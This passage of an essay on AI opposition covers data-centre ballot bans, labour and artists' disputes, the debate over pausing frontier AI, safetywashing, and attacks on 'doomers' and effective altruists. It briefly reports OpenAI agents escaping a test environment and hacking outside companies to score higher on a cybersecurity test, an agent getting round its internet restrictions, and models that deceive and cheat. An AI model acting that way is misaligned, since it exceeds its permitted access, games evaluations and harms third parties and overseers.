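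Some campaigners also think the choice of sites repeats an old injustice. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged the pollution from Elon Musk's xAI data centre. According to the article, data centres are more likely to be in communities of colour, and activists want a real say in whether companies build them there at all. AI ethicists study this kind of harm, in which some people benefit and others bear the burdens, but the campaigners' remedy may be to halt construction.

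In a May 2026 Gallup poll cited by Truthout (2026), seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area. A Quinnipiac poll in September put opposition at 72%, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* (Trish, 2026) cites a survey in which majorities of both parties were opposed, with 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans against. All these polls asked about a data centre nearby, so they don't measure opposition to data centres elsewhere or to the AI models that run in them.

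Nobody seems to have an authoritative count of local moratoriums and bans. Truthout says more than 500 jurisdictions had approved one before the November 2026 elections, but gives no source. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* mentions more than 300 local bans. The figures may differ partly because only the larger one explicitly includes temporary moratoriums.

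The ballot results are firmer, although news reports gave several totals. The best count comes from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. Bonatesta (2026) reported there, in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, that voters chose limits in 40 of 41 local contests on 3 November. The other common figure, 46 of 47, comes from McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, and covers the whole year up to 13 November. Both figures are right, because towns had decided six measures earlier in the year (Montminy, 2026, *Data Centers on the Ballot*).

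Truthout's statement that 40 of 41 restrictions "passed" is less accurate, because Ballotpedia counted which side won, and the side that wanted limits sometimes won by voting no. For example, one community voted against opening publicly owned land to data centres, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

Most of the measures also fell well short of a ban, although all ten states voted for one according to the headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Voters approved five full bans (in California, Florida and Ohio) and twelve partial ones. Three towns in Maine adopted six-month moratoriums, and two measures in Illinois only expressed opposition. Truthout's figure of 11 "outright bans" in Ohio seems to combine Ballotpedia's three full bans there with its eight partial ones.

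Many partial bans apply only to data centres above a certain size. In Trenton, Ohio, 80% of voters chose to prohibit data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts. National Law Review explains that limits of about this size allow what the public thinks of as a normal data centre but exclude the enormous ones technology companies now want. A measure in Kansas sets its limit by water use, barring for ten years any facility that uses more than 100,000 gallons a day.

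The one exception, in Harwood, North Dakota, is weak evidence of support for data centres. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, reports that residents rejected extra reviews for large developments of any kind by 325 votes to 105. The measure would not have affected the data centre already under construction there. The mayor, who opposed the measure, said that it could have hurt other businesses and that the town couldn't easily afford the reviews.

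Opponents won their clearest victory in Monterey Park, California, where voters banned data centres by 86% to 14% in June 2026. The ban covers at least one project that was almost ready to build, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026). Most votes have had less immediate effect. In Ohio, projects that already have permits will probably go ahead, according to WVXU. Tom's Hardware reports that local bans have delayed only three developments, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expect to bring 38 gigawatts online by 2027. Bans may even benefit the owners of existing data centres, who will probably face less competition and could possibly charge higher rents, according to National Law Review.

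Opponents have also failed to win a halt at the state level. Maine's governor vetoed a moratorium, according to MultiState, and a proposed Ohio ban on data centres above 25 megawatts did not make the 2026 ballot. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a national moratorium.

A limit on a data center's power use applies whatever its computers are doing, so voters can slow the expansion of AI without having an opinion about AI.

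### Workers and artists

Some workers fear losing their jobs to AI, and others resent having to use it. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) describes companies that track how much their staff use AI and penalise those who use it too little. It also cites more than 100,000 American job cuts in 2026 for which employers gave AI as a reason. That figure is based on company announcements, and an employer who had planned to cut staff anyway might prefer to blame technology.

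Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly because they feared studios would use software to write scripts and pay people only to tidy them up. They won a contract under which AI output does not count as a writer's work and a studio cannot require a writer to use AI. Writers may still use it if the studio agrees. Although the strike halted film production, the writers' demand on AI was fairly narrow. They accepted that AI would exist and bargained over who controls its use.

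Other workers refuse to build certain systems. Employees' protests led Google to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google's staff later campaigned unsuccessfully against Project Nimbus, a contract with the Israeli government. Pi and colleagues say the Nimbus contract prevents Google from withdrawing its services, so by signing it the company gave up the option it had used to end the Maven dispute.

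Artists and authors complain that companies trained models on their work without permission and now sell a cheap substitute for it. In a lawsuit over pirated books, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files. Luccioni and LaCroix call the settlement the largest known copyright recovery. It was a limited victory for people who object to the training itself, because Anthropic could keep its models and the judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use.

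Many artists go further and refuse to use AI at all. Luccioni and LaCroix cite a 2026 study of visual artists in which 99% disliked AI and 85% completely refused to use it. This refusal can harm other artists when it turns into policing their work for AI use. Authors have lost book deals and prize nominations on suspicion of using AI, and Luccioni and LaCroix say the accusations have fallen disproportionately on Black and other non-white writers. Detection software is unreliable in such cases, and early studies found it biased against non-native speakers.

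### The Luddites and their modern admirers

The Luddite knitters who smashed stocking frames in 1811 objected to how some employers used the machines, although in everyday speech a Luddite is someone who dislikes or fears new technology. William Lee had invented the frame in 1589, and the knitters had worked on such machines all their lives. Yorkshire's cloth finishers did fight a newer machine, the shearing frame, which threatened to replace them altogether.

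The historian Eric Hobsbawm called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot" in *The Machine Breakers* (1952). Trade unions were illegal, and wrecking an employer's property was one of the few ways workers could put pressure on him. In a threatening letter of 1812, Luddites in Yorkshire demanded that Parliament put down "all Machinery hurtful to Commonality", meaning machines that harmed the common people rather than all machines. The government sent soldiers and hanged some of the leaders, and employers went on installing the machines.

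Writers who reclaim the name "Luddite" today usually mean this selective opposition. Brian Merchant, in *Blood in the Machine* (2023), compares the factory owners of 1811 with modern technology companies, and argues that people should be free to reject a technology that harms them to benefit its owners. A Luddite in this sense can own a phone and use a chatbot, and might want an agreement like the screenwriters' contract, even though it did not ban AI.

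A campaigner who adopts the name has to explain its history before making the argument, and opponents can rely on audiences knowing it only as an insult.

### Religious and right-wing critics

Religious critics often object to what AI implies about people. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a Vatican document on AI and human intelligence, warns against treating AI as a form of human intelligence rather than a product of it, and against making a machine a substitute for God. The Vatican does not oppose AI in general, and the document welcomes its use in medicine and education. However, Pope Francis called on governments to ban weapons that can select and attack people without human control.

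Right-wing populists see technology companies as a threat to families, workers and local government. In 2025 they fought a proposal in Congress to bar states for ten years from enforcing their own AI laws. Steve Bannon and Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, were among the opponents, and the Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1. Its supporters called it a moratorium, but it would have halted state regulation rather than AI development, so the populists were defending states' power to regulate AI. But that December Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

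Some Republicans have been willing to restrict data centres directly. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, signed a law in May 2026 to protect residents from the costs and environmental damage of the largest ones. Edgewater, a strongly Republican town in Florida, banned new data centres in November with 77% of the vote.

### When does an ethicist ask for abandonment?

Most AI ethicists want companies and governments to fix their systems, but some become opponents by asking them to abandon one. Pi and colleagues studied disputes that help explain when this happens, and sorted the objections by what people were contesting. The last column of the table, which is not from their study, shows whether a system that made fewer mistakes would satisfy the critics.

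| What people contest | Example | Would fewer mistakes be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| An output | Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a fare | Yes, with compensation |
| The design | A Dutch childcare benefits algorithm treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk | Only after a redesign |
| The purpose | São Paulo's metro used facial recognition on passengers | No |
| The institution's conduct | Idaho claimed that its formula for Medicaid budgets was a trade secret | No, people also need disclosure and a way to appeal |
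| The infrastructure | A company planned a data centre near people's homes | No |

The same incident can lead to either demand. After a faulty facial-recognition match, Detroit police falsely accused a woman who was eight months pregnant. The police chief blamed poor investigative work, and someone who agreed with him would ask for better procedures. Someone who thinks police should not search for faces this way at all would want the software removed, and might worry more about a more accurate version.

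Well before ChatGPT, scholars had proposed tests for deciding when not to build a technology. In *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)* (2011), Eric Baumer and Six Silberman suggested asking whether a simpler or non-technical approach would work as well, whether the technology would cause more trouble than the problem it addresses, and whether it solves only the part of the problem that a computer can handle. An Argentine system for predicting teenage pregnancy seems to fail the last test. Critics said it reduced a complex social problem to a calculation, an objection that better data would not have resolved.

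In *Resisting AI* (2022), Dan McQuillan argues that machine learning sorts people by statistical patterns that already reflect inequality, and so tends to reinforce that inequality even when its makers mean well. He therefore doubts that ethical guidelines can reform the technology and wants people to resist it collectively.

One reply is that people can be arbitrary too. When Arkansas used an algorithm to set hours of home care, officials defended it as more objective than human assessors, who might show favouritism. That concern is reasonable, and anyone who wants such a system abandoned should say what will replace it. But the officials' defence did not hold up well. Nearly half of recipients lost a substantial amount of care, and the state eventually abandoned the algorithm after lawsuits and public anger.

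Luccioni and LaCroix offer another reply to people who reject all AI. Doctors can look for breast cancer with a huge language model or with a small program that uses a fraction of the energy. Both are AI, but an argument against the first may not apply to the second.

Reformers can lose patience and ask for a system to be abandoned, because repairing it requires the cooperation of the institution that caused the problem. Idaho, for example, promised a replacement for its budget formula in a 2017 settlement and still had not fully delivered it in 2026. But Pi and colleagues note that systems that institutions withdraw sometimes reappear elsewhere.

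### Does "AI" name anything in particular?

Luccioni, who studies AI's environmental effects, and LaCroix, a philosopher, share many of the protesters' grievances but think that protesting against "AI" helps the companies. The word can refer to a method, a model, an app, a data center or a machine that nobody has built. There is no agreed test for what counts as AI, and the things called AI may have no feature in common. Protesters often switch between these meanings. Their posters show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use, and vandals wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls of a Montreal research institute.

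Luccioni and LaCroix argue that when people talk about so many different things as one, that thing begins to look like an agent with a will of its own. Companies can then blame it for decisions their managers made, as the ethicists warned in their reply to the pause letter. Luccioni and LaCroix also think protest helps sell the product, much as Bender thinks talk of extinction does. They call the result a moral panic, the sociologist Stanley Cohen's term for public alarm at an exaggerated threat. They consider this one unusual because the people selling the product help spread the alarm.

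They are most persuasive about blame. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, but still had to compensate the passenger. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave them another good example in 2026, when he said he expected the world to burn a lot more fossil fuel for several years and that anyone who wants to make progress on climate change should "lean into AI". Yet the programs most useful to climate scientists are mostly small predictive models, while the new data centres mainly serve language models. Critics who attack "AI" in general make it easier for him to defend language models by citing the benefits of the predictive ones.

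The claim that protests amplify hype has much less support. Luccioni and LaCroix don't measure this effect, and it would be hard to trace changes in a company's share price or funding to a demonstration. Their charge of moral panic also fits poorly with their description of data-centre moratoriums, strikes and copyright lawsuits as direct reactions to real hardship. If those reactions are justified, the panic must lie mainly in talk of extinction, and the vagueness of the word "AI" does not distinguish justified opposition from panic.

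Luccioni and LaCroix also go too far when they say that policy to govern "AI" must fail if the word names no unified class of technologies. Laws often define a loose word for their own purposes. They report that the European Union's AI Act now requires companies to mark AI-generated content, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to do so. The Act defines AI very broadly, but this duty is specific enough for companies to follow.

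### Can a protest work with a vague target?

In August 2020 students in London chanted "fuck the algorithm" because the British government had used a formula to set A-level grades after cancelling exams. They wanted their teachers' assessments instead, and they won within days. Their slogan was about as vague as the one in Luccioni and LaCroix's title, but everyone knew which algorithm they meant, who could withdraw it and what could replace it.

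Pi and colleagues found that in the cases that succeeded quickly, the harm was visible, people could trace it to an institution's decision, and the institution had a cheap alternative. They place the 2023 pause letter at the other extreme. It achieved little or nothing, partly because its demand was so broad. But the letter also concerned harms that had not yet happened, and it threatened the industry's commercial plans, so we can't tell from its failure how much the breadth of the demand mattered. The campaign against Project Nimbus also failed, even though it named a single contract. Pi and colleagues chose their 43 cases for variety and took them from public records, so we also can't infer from them how often precise or vague protests succeed in general.

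The data-centre campaigns suggest that a protest can begin with a vague target if somebody makes it precise before the decision. Ohio's voters worried about bills, noise, water and the power of large companies. A statewide coalition of lawyers and residents worked with more than a dozen communities to draft ballot measures, and a town that approved a limit of 25 megawatts didn't have to agree on what AI is. But a precise limit also shows companies what they can still build. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are now looking for small projects of 20 to 30 megawatts, though delays at their largest sites are another reason.

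If nobody states a precise demand, the companies can choose how to respond. OpenAI has started calling its data centres "compute campuses", according to Truthout, although nobody seems to have asked for a new name. Google has said it will stop requiring local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, after residents complained about secrecy.

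## Is calling for a pause part of AI safety or opposition to AI?

Many people who call for a pause describe their campaign as AI safety, which residents who fight a data centre rarely do. They belong to AI safety because they do policy work to keep AI under human control. They also belong to the opposition because they want to stop companies from training the most powerful systems for a while. Some safety researchers still don't want to be associated with them, mostly because they think a pause would fail or make things worse.

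### The case for waiting

The argument for a pause as a safety measure starts from what Krueger calls the assurance problem. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a Google DeepMind researcher who says people can test whether an AI system behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so "when it matters". If nobody can tell whether a system is safe, and a mistake could be irreversible, the safe choice is not to build it yet. Regulators in other industries reason the same way. American authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months after two crashes, though they did not oppose aviation.

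But Boeing's engineers already knew what a safe airliner looked like, whereas nobody can yet describe the test a superintelligence would have to pass. Waiting would also delay medical cures if AI would bring them sooner. Dario Amodei, who worked on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and now runs Anthropic, mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He nevertheless argues for slowing down, though not for stopping, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026).

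Holly Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, argues that people don't need to agree on which danger is real. She mainly fears extinction, but she also worries that AI systems might be sentient and that people might mistreat them. Whatever members worry about, she thinks the sensible next step is to stop making AI more powerful until people understand what they are doing. She finds the feud between AI ethics and AI safety silly because she thinks a pause would help with both.

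This argument is persuasive about harms that more powerful models would cause. But a pause on new training would not help someone whom hiring software rejected last year, and companies could keep selling that software. Ethicists seeking redress for that person would still have to compete with other campaigners for politicians' time.

### Could a pause make AI more dangerous?

A common objection is that careful developers would stop while careless ones carried on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company's next model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's has a 15% chance. If everyone pauses, researchers use the time to cut the risk to 2.5%. If only the careful company pauses, the rival builds the model instead. Let *w* be the probability that the pause binds everyone. Pausing is then safer than continuing if:

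2.5*w* + 15(1 − *w*) < 5, or *w* > 0.8

The pause needs at least an 80% chance of holding. But if the rival's risk is only 6%, the answer is very different:

2.5*w* + 6(1 − *w*) < 5, or *w* > 0.29

The objection therefore depends heavily on how much more dangerous the rivals are, and every company has reasons to overestimate how safe it is compared with its rivals. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Amodei acknowledges that similar but less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic.

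Campaigners can also reply that they want a treaty, which would bind the careless too, but getting one looks difficult. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto Romero reports that Donald Trump answered Amodei's essay with "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The newspaper had some reason for suspicion, because Amodei also supports restricting exports of advanced chips to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Washington and Beijing have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but far less than a treaty.

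Some people who cite China would probably oppose a pause even if China joined it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei gives three reasons against stopping: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. A pause that bound everyone would address only the first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz repeats Scott Alexander's request that Amodei say whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included all the relevant parties, and presumes he wouldn't. The question is worth asking anyone whose stated objection is that rivals won't stop.

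Another objection is that a pause could create a stockpile of unused computing power, which researchers call a hardware overhang. If governments stop large training runs but factories keep making chips, developers will have far more computing power at the end of the pause than at the start. If the supply doubled every year, for example, the first company to resume after three years could train a model with eight times as much computing power. Without the pause, researchers would have had two intermediate models to study, and might have noticed a problem while it was still small.

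Governments could reduce the overhang by limiting the size of data centres or the production of chips. Some critics of PauseAI would prefer these measures to limits on training. Governments could also require companies to resume training in small steps, with testing at each step. This seems easier to defend because it wouldn't restrict chips that people want for other purposes.

A pause can also come too early. Amodei thinks the one proposed in 2023 "made little sense", because studying the alignment of those models was like doing human psychology experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so they give researchers much more to study, and he thinks even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. His criticism of the 2023 proposal is fair if the pause was meant only for laboratory work, but governments could have used the time to write laws and train inspectors.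 The same criticism is an odd reason to oppose a pause in 2026, when by his own account researchers have plenty to do.

The remaining worry is about reputation. On a forum where safety researchers debate strategy, one writer who shares PauseAI's goal and likes its members called the group harmful to AI safety. He thought its slogans and pickets would remind people of activists who vandalize or lie, though he didn't accuse PauseAI of doing either, and that this would make the public less willing to trust safety researchers. A reader replied that this would matter a great deal if true, but that the post offered no analysis that would change his mind.

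Some indirect evidence supports the worry. In 2026, employees of AI companies used the word "pacing" in a letter about slowing down. Mowshowitz thinks avoiding "pause", "slowdown" and "shutdown" helped, which suggests that these words still put some people off. But company executives signed the letter, so people can now discuss slowing down in public without losing their standing in the industry.

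### Does safety work speed AI up?

Some campaigners make the opposite charge, that safety researchers inside companies help build the systems they fear. This is partly true, since alignment techniques turned GPT-3's abilities into a product. Customers are more likely to buy a model they can trust, and the sales pay for the next model.

Safety can also help a company hire. Amodei says Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because of one of its responsible practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and it is his main answer to the charge that Anthropic makes the danger worse. He admits that the strategy works better for a leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

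Nobody has measured whether the good practices that spread this way outweigh the acceleration. Mowshowitz doubts that they do, because he considers even the best company's safety work badly inadequate. He also points out that candidates may praise a practice just to show that they will fit in. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, which makes it a weaker reason to stay in the lead.

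Researchers at other companies give the simpler defence that leaving or stopping alone would change little. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that nobody is willing to leave unilaterally, and concluded that the companies must coordinate. His colleague Geoff Penington said he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now rather wishes they were harder to find. Both sound sincere and both are still doing the work, and a critic could quote their statements for either side.

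### Ethics washing and safetywashing

Ethics washing means publicising principles, advisory boards or research to look responsible and delay binding rules. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the accusation in *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019), after serving on the European Commission's expert group on AI. He had helped draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens. Industry representatives objected to the phrase, and the published guidelines listed "critical concerns" instead. That same spring, Google announced an outside ethics council that could only give advice, then dissolved it about a week later after employees protested against one member.

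These cases, together with the departures of Gebru and Mitchell, are decent evidence that ethics bodies and staff lose when they obstruct an institution's plans. They are weaker evidence that such bodies prevent regulation, since the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans some of the social scoring that the guidelines had not ruled out.

Safetywashing is the same accusation applied to safety. Richard Ren and colleagues tested one version of it in *Safetywashing* (2024). They measured the general ability of dozens of language models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed it. A company could therefore train a larger model and report its higher "safety" score as progress without having done any safety work. Other benchmarks didn't follow general ability, so the finding is a reason to distrust particular scores but not the whole field.

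The political version is harder to test. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, who fear that Amodei's proposed rules would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". They say nobody knows how to reliably predict what a model might do, so a regulator who approves models one by one will approve some dangerous ones.

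Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agrees with much of what Amodei proposes but judges Anthropic by its lobbying. He says the company has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft that would have overridden certain state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Bullock suggests writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it. Amodei has promised to make such legislation one of his top priorities.

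Asking what a company gives up or risks for a commitment is more useful than trying to judge its sincerity. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Anthropic also risks exposing trade secrets by inviting outside evaluators. Mowshowitz says this risk is why the evaluators haven't received the full "employee-like access" that Anthropic and OpenAI promised.

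### What the companies and their staff did in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

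The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, correctly reported this as a request for tools to use if a slowdown ever became necessary. 6abc's headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), presented it as a demand for one. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thought the letter was too soft. He said the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed over whether its chance of disaster was 2–20% or 90%.

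Amodei went further in his September essay and wanted companies to slow down soon. He proposed that every frontier company admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, while Elon Musk said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Pausing releases in this way wouldn't help if the danger came from a model inside the laboratory, as it did at OpenAI in July.

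In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He observes that when Amodei wrote the essay, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would tend to preserve Anthropic's lead. That gives outsiders a reason to want someone else to set the pace, though it doesn't show that the pace is safe.

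Both companies did stop some of their work. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It stopped more training in September, after an agent got round the restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

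In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model, though no accident had preceded the decision. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company put off pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, by at least six weeks. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and security work, but smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also kept selling AI. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, notes that the company had released two frontier models earlier that month.

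The company will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Even if training took no time, this would allow at most 26 rounds of improvement a year (365 ÷ 14). According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would allow only four to six rounds. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI considers even the longer wait too short. Older models can presumably keep helping with research during the wait, which may reduce its effect.

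In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed itself to pausing training if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change made the objection about careless rivals part of company policy. Nine months later, Anthropic voluntarily delayed its next model, which was close to what it had stopped promising to do. But without the promise, outsiders have no commitment to hold the company to, and it can end a voluntary delay whenever it wants.

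The table compares these actions and proposals with PauseAI's demand. It also includes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September.

| | What slows or stops | Until when | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Nothing yet | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training, testing and running its most capable models with tools | OpenAI is confident in new safeguards | OpenAI |
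| Amodei's September essay | The rate of progress at all frontier companies | Safety work can keep up | Companies and governments, with outside evaluators checking |
| Anthropic's November delay | Pretraining of one model | January or later | Anthropic |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligence, and other advanced AI | Never for superintelligence; for the rest, comprehensive federal rules are in place | Congress |
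| PauseAI | Training of the most powerful general AI systems | Developers can guarantee safety, and the systems are under democratic control | An international agency |

### What would make building acceptable?

Asking what would end the pause settles some of the cases. OpenAI's pauses were to end when OpenAI was satisfied, so they were safety measures by a company that intended to keep building. No evidence would persuade Stop AI to accept AGI, so it is an opponent of AGI even though its reason is safety. PauseAI opposes one kind of training until its conditions are met, and has no objection in principle to what might come afterwards.

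Amodei is closer to PauseAI than his dismissal of pausing suggests. He writes that if Anthropic came to believe it was impossible to build AI safely, "we would stop". So he and PauseAI both think people should build advanced AI only if they can do it safely. But Anthropic will continue unless it becomes convinced of the danger, while PauseAI wants companies to stop until they can show that it is safe to continue. They also differ on who should judge. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, or why he expects to notice if he is wrong.

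The question doesn't help classify the employees' letter, because the signatories would answer it differently. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an "indefinite ban". Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, opposed stopping and promised to fight any attempt to pause forever. Both could ask for the same tools because nobody had yet proposed using them.

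It also leaves open how to classify a pause whose conditions may never be met. A critic of PauseAI on the same forum argued that the group has no realistic way to lift its pause and so really wants to stop AI indefinitely. If that is right, PauseAI's members and supporters of a permanent ban are asking for the same thing in practice, and only a technical breakthrough would show whether their aims differ.

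OpenAI is harder to classify than its business suggests. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but also want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A firm, permanent limit would stop companies from building some systems they might otherwise be able to build, so supporting one would mean opposing a specified part of AI. UA.News describes the proposed limits as flexible, so they may restrict very little. Still, a campaigner who asked for a firm version would probably be called anti-AI, though hardly anyone would call Altman that.

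## Who uses the labels "doomer", "effective altruist" and "anti-AI", and why?

The label a person gets in this debate depends on what they want, who applies it and what the labeller stands to gain.

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn called this sort of labelling "boundary work" in a 1983 article on how scientists tell the public which activities count as science. One of his examples is the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who competed with clergymen for authority and with engineers for support. Tyndall stressed that science was useful and rested on observed facts when he argued against the clergy, but when he argued against the engineers, he stressed that scientists sought knowledge for its own sake and shouldn't have to prove it useful. Both descriptions were defensible, and he chose the one that excluded the rival he was facing.

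Gieryn found that scientists do this to extend their authority into someone else's field, to keep rivals out by calling them amateurs or frauds, or to protect themselves from outside control. By Krueger's account, the people who stretched "AI safety" around 2015 to include self-driving cars were trying to extend their authority. The theory fits governments and investors less well, because they can attack a field without wanting a place in it. But they use much the same technique, describing a group by whichever trait makes it look most foreign.

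### From "doomer" to "Doomer Industrial Complex"

"Doomer" is older than the AI debate. In the 2000s, people on internet forums used it for those who expected oil shortages to bring down industrial society. The word suggests someone who has given up or who enjoys predicting the worst. It poorly describes campaigners who lobby for treaties, since they would have little reason to lobby if they thought disaster was certain.

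Journalists don't agree on whether "doomer" is neutral. A September story carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2025), which featured Nate Soares of MIRI, put "AI Doomers" in quotation marks. A year later, Scribner (2026), in the Axios story *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, used the term without quotation marks, writing that Trump had "bashed AI doomers" on social media. Nine days later, Curi and Caputo (2026), also at Axios, put "doomerism" in quotation marks in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, which reported an effort to make Dario Amodei the face of it.

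In July 2025 Amodei told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that he gets "very angry" when people call him a doomer. His January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", warned readers against "doomerism", by which he meant both the belief that disaster is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about risk. He was distinguishing himself from doomers while others wanted to count him as one. By September he was asking the industry to slow down, and Trump's allies easily grouped him with the people he had criticised.

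A few people accept the word with a shrug. Liron Shapira, who supports PauseAI, hosts a podcast called *Doom Debates*.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's adviser on AI, says organisations linked to effective altruism form a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation. The phrase implies that they are funded and coordinated as well as pessimistic. This is partly accurate, because effective altruist donors fund much of AI safety. But Scribner also notes that Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder now called Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, the company that started the AI boom.

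### How "effective altruist" became an accusation

In September 2026 the Trump administration began to attack effective altruism by name. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that officials were casting effective altruists as the enemy. A Department of Defense account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" over a picture of Trump saluting. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian". Trump told Nvidia's Jensen Huang that "the whole thing is a hoax", without using the term "effective altruism".

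*Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) describes a memo circulating in the White House that called effective altruism alarmist, globalist and cult-like. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the military contractor Palantir, compared the obsession with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. According to *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (Khaleej Times, 2026), the New York Post called the movement a "wacky cult" and the Daily Caller called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel". The White House memo also accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families". Some effective altruists do care about shrimp suffering, but this is irrelevant to whether anyone can control an AI system.

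Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, think the administration wants to discredit public anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. Effective altruism is a convenient target. In a 2024 survey, 70% of its members leaned left, 75% were white, 68.8% were male and their average age was 32.4. It is easier for a politician to ask voters whether they trust young graduates who worry about the welfare of shrimp than to argue that an AI system can't escape.

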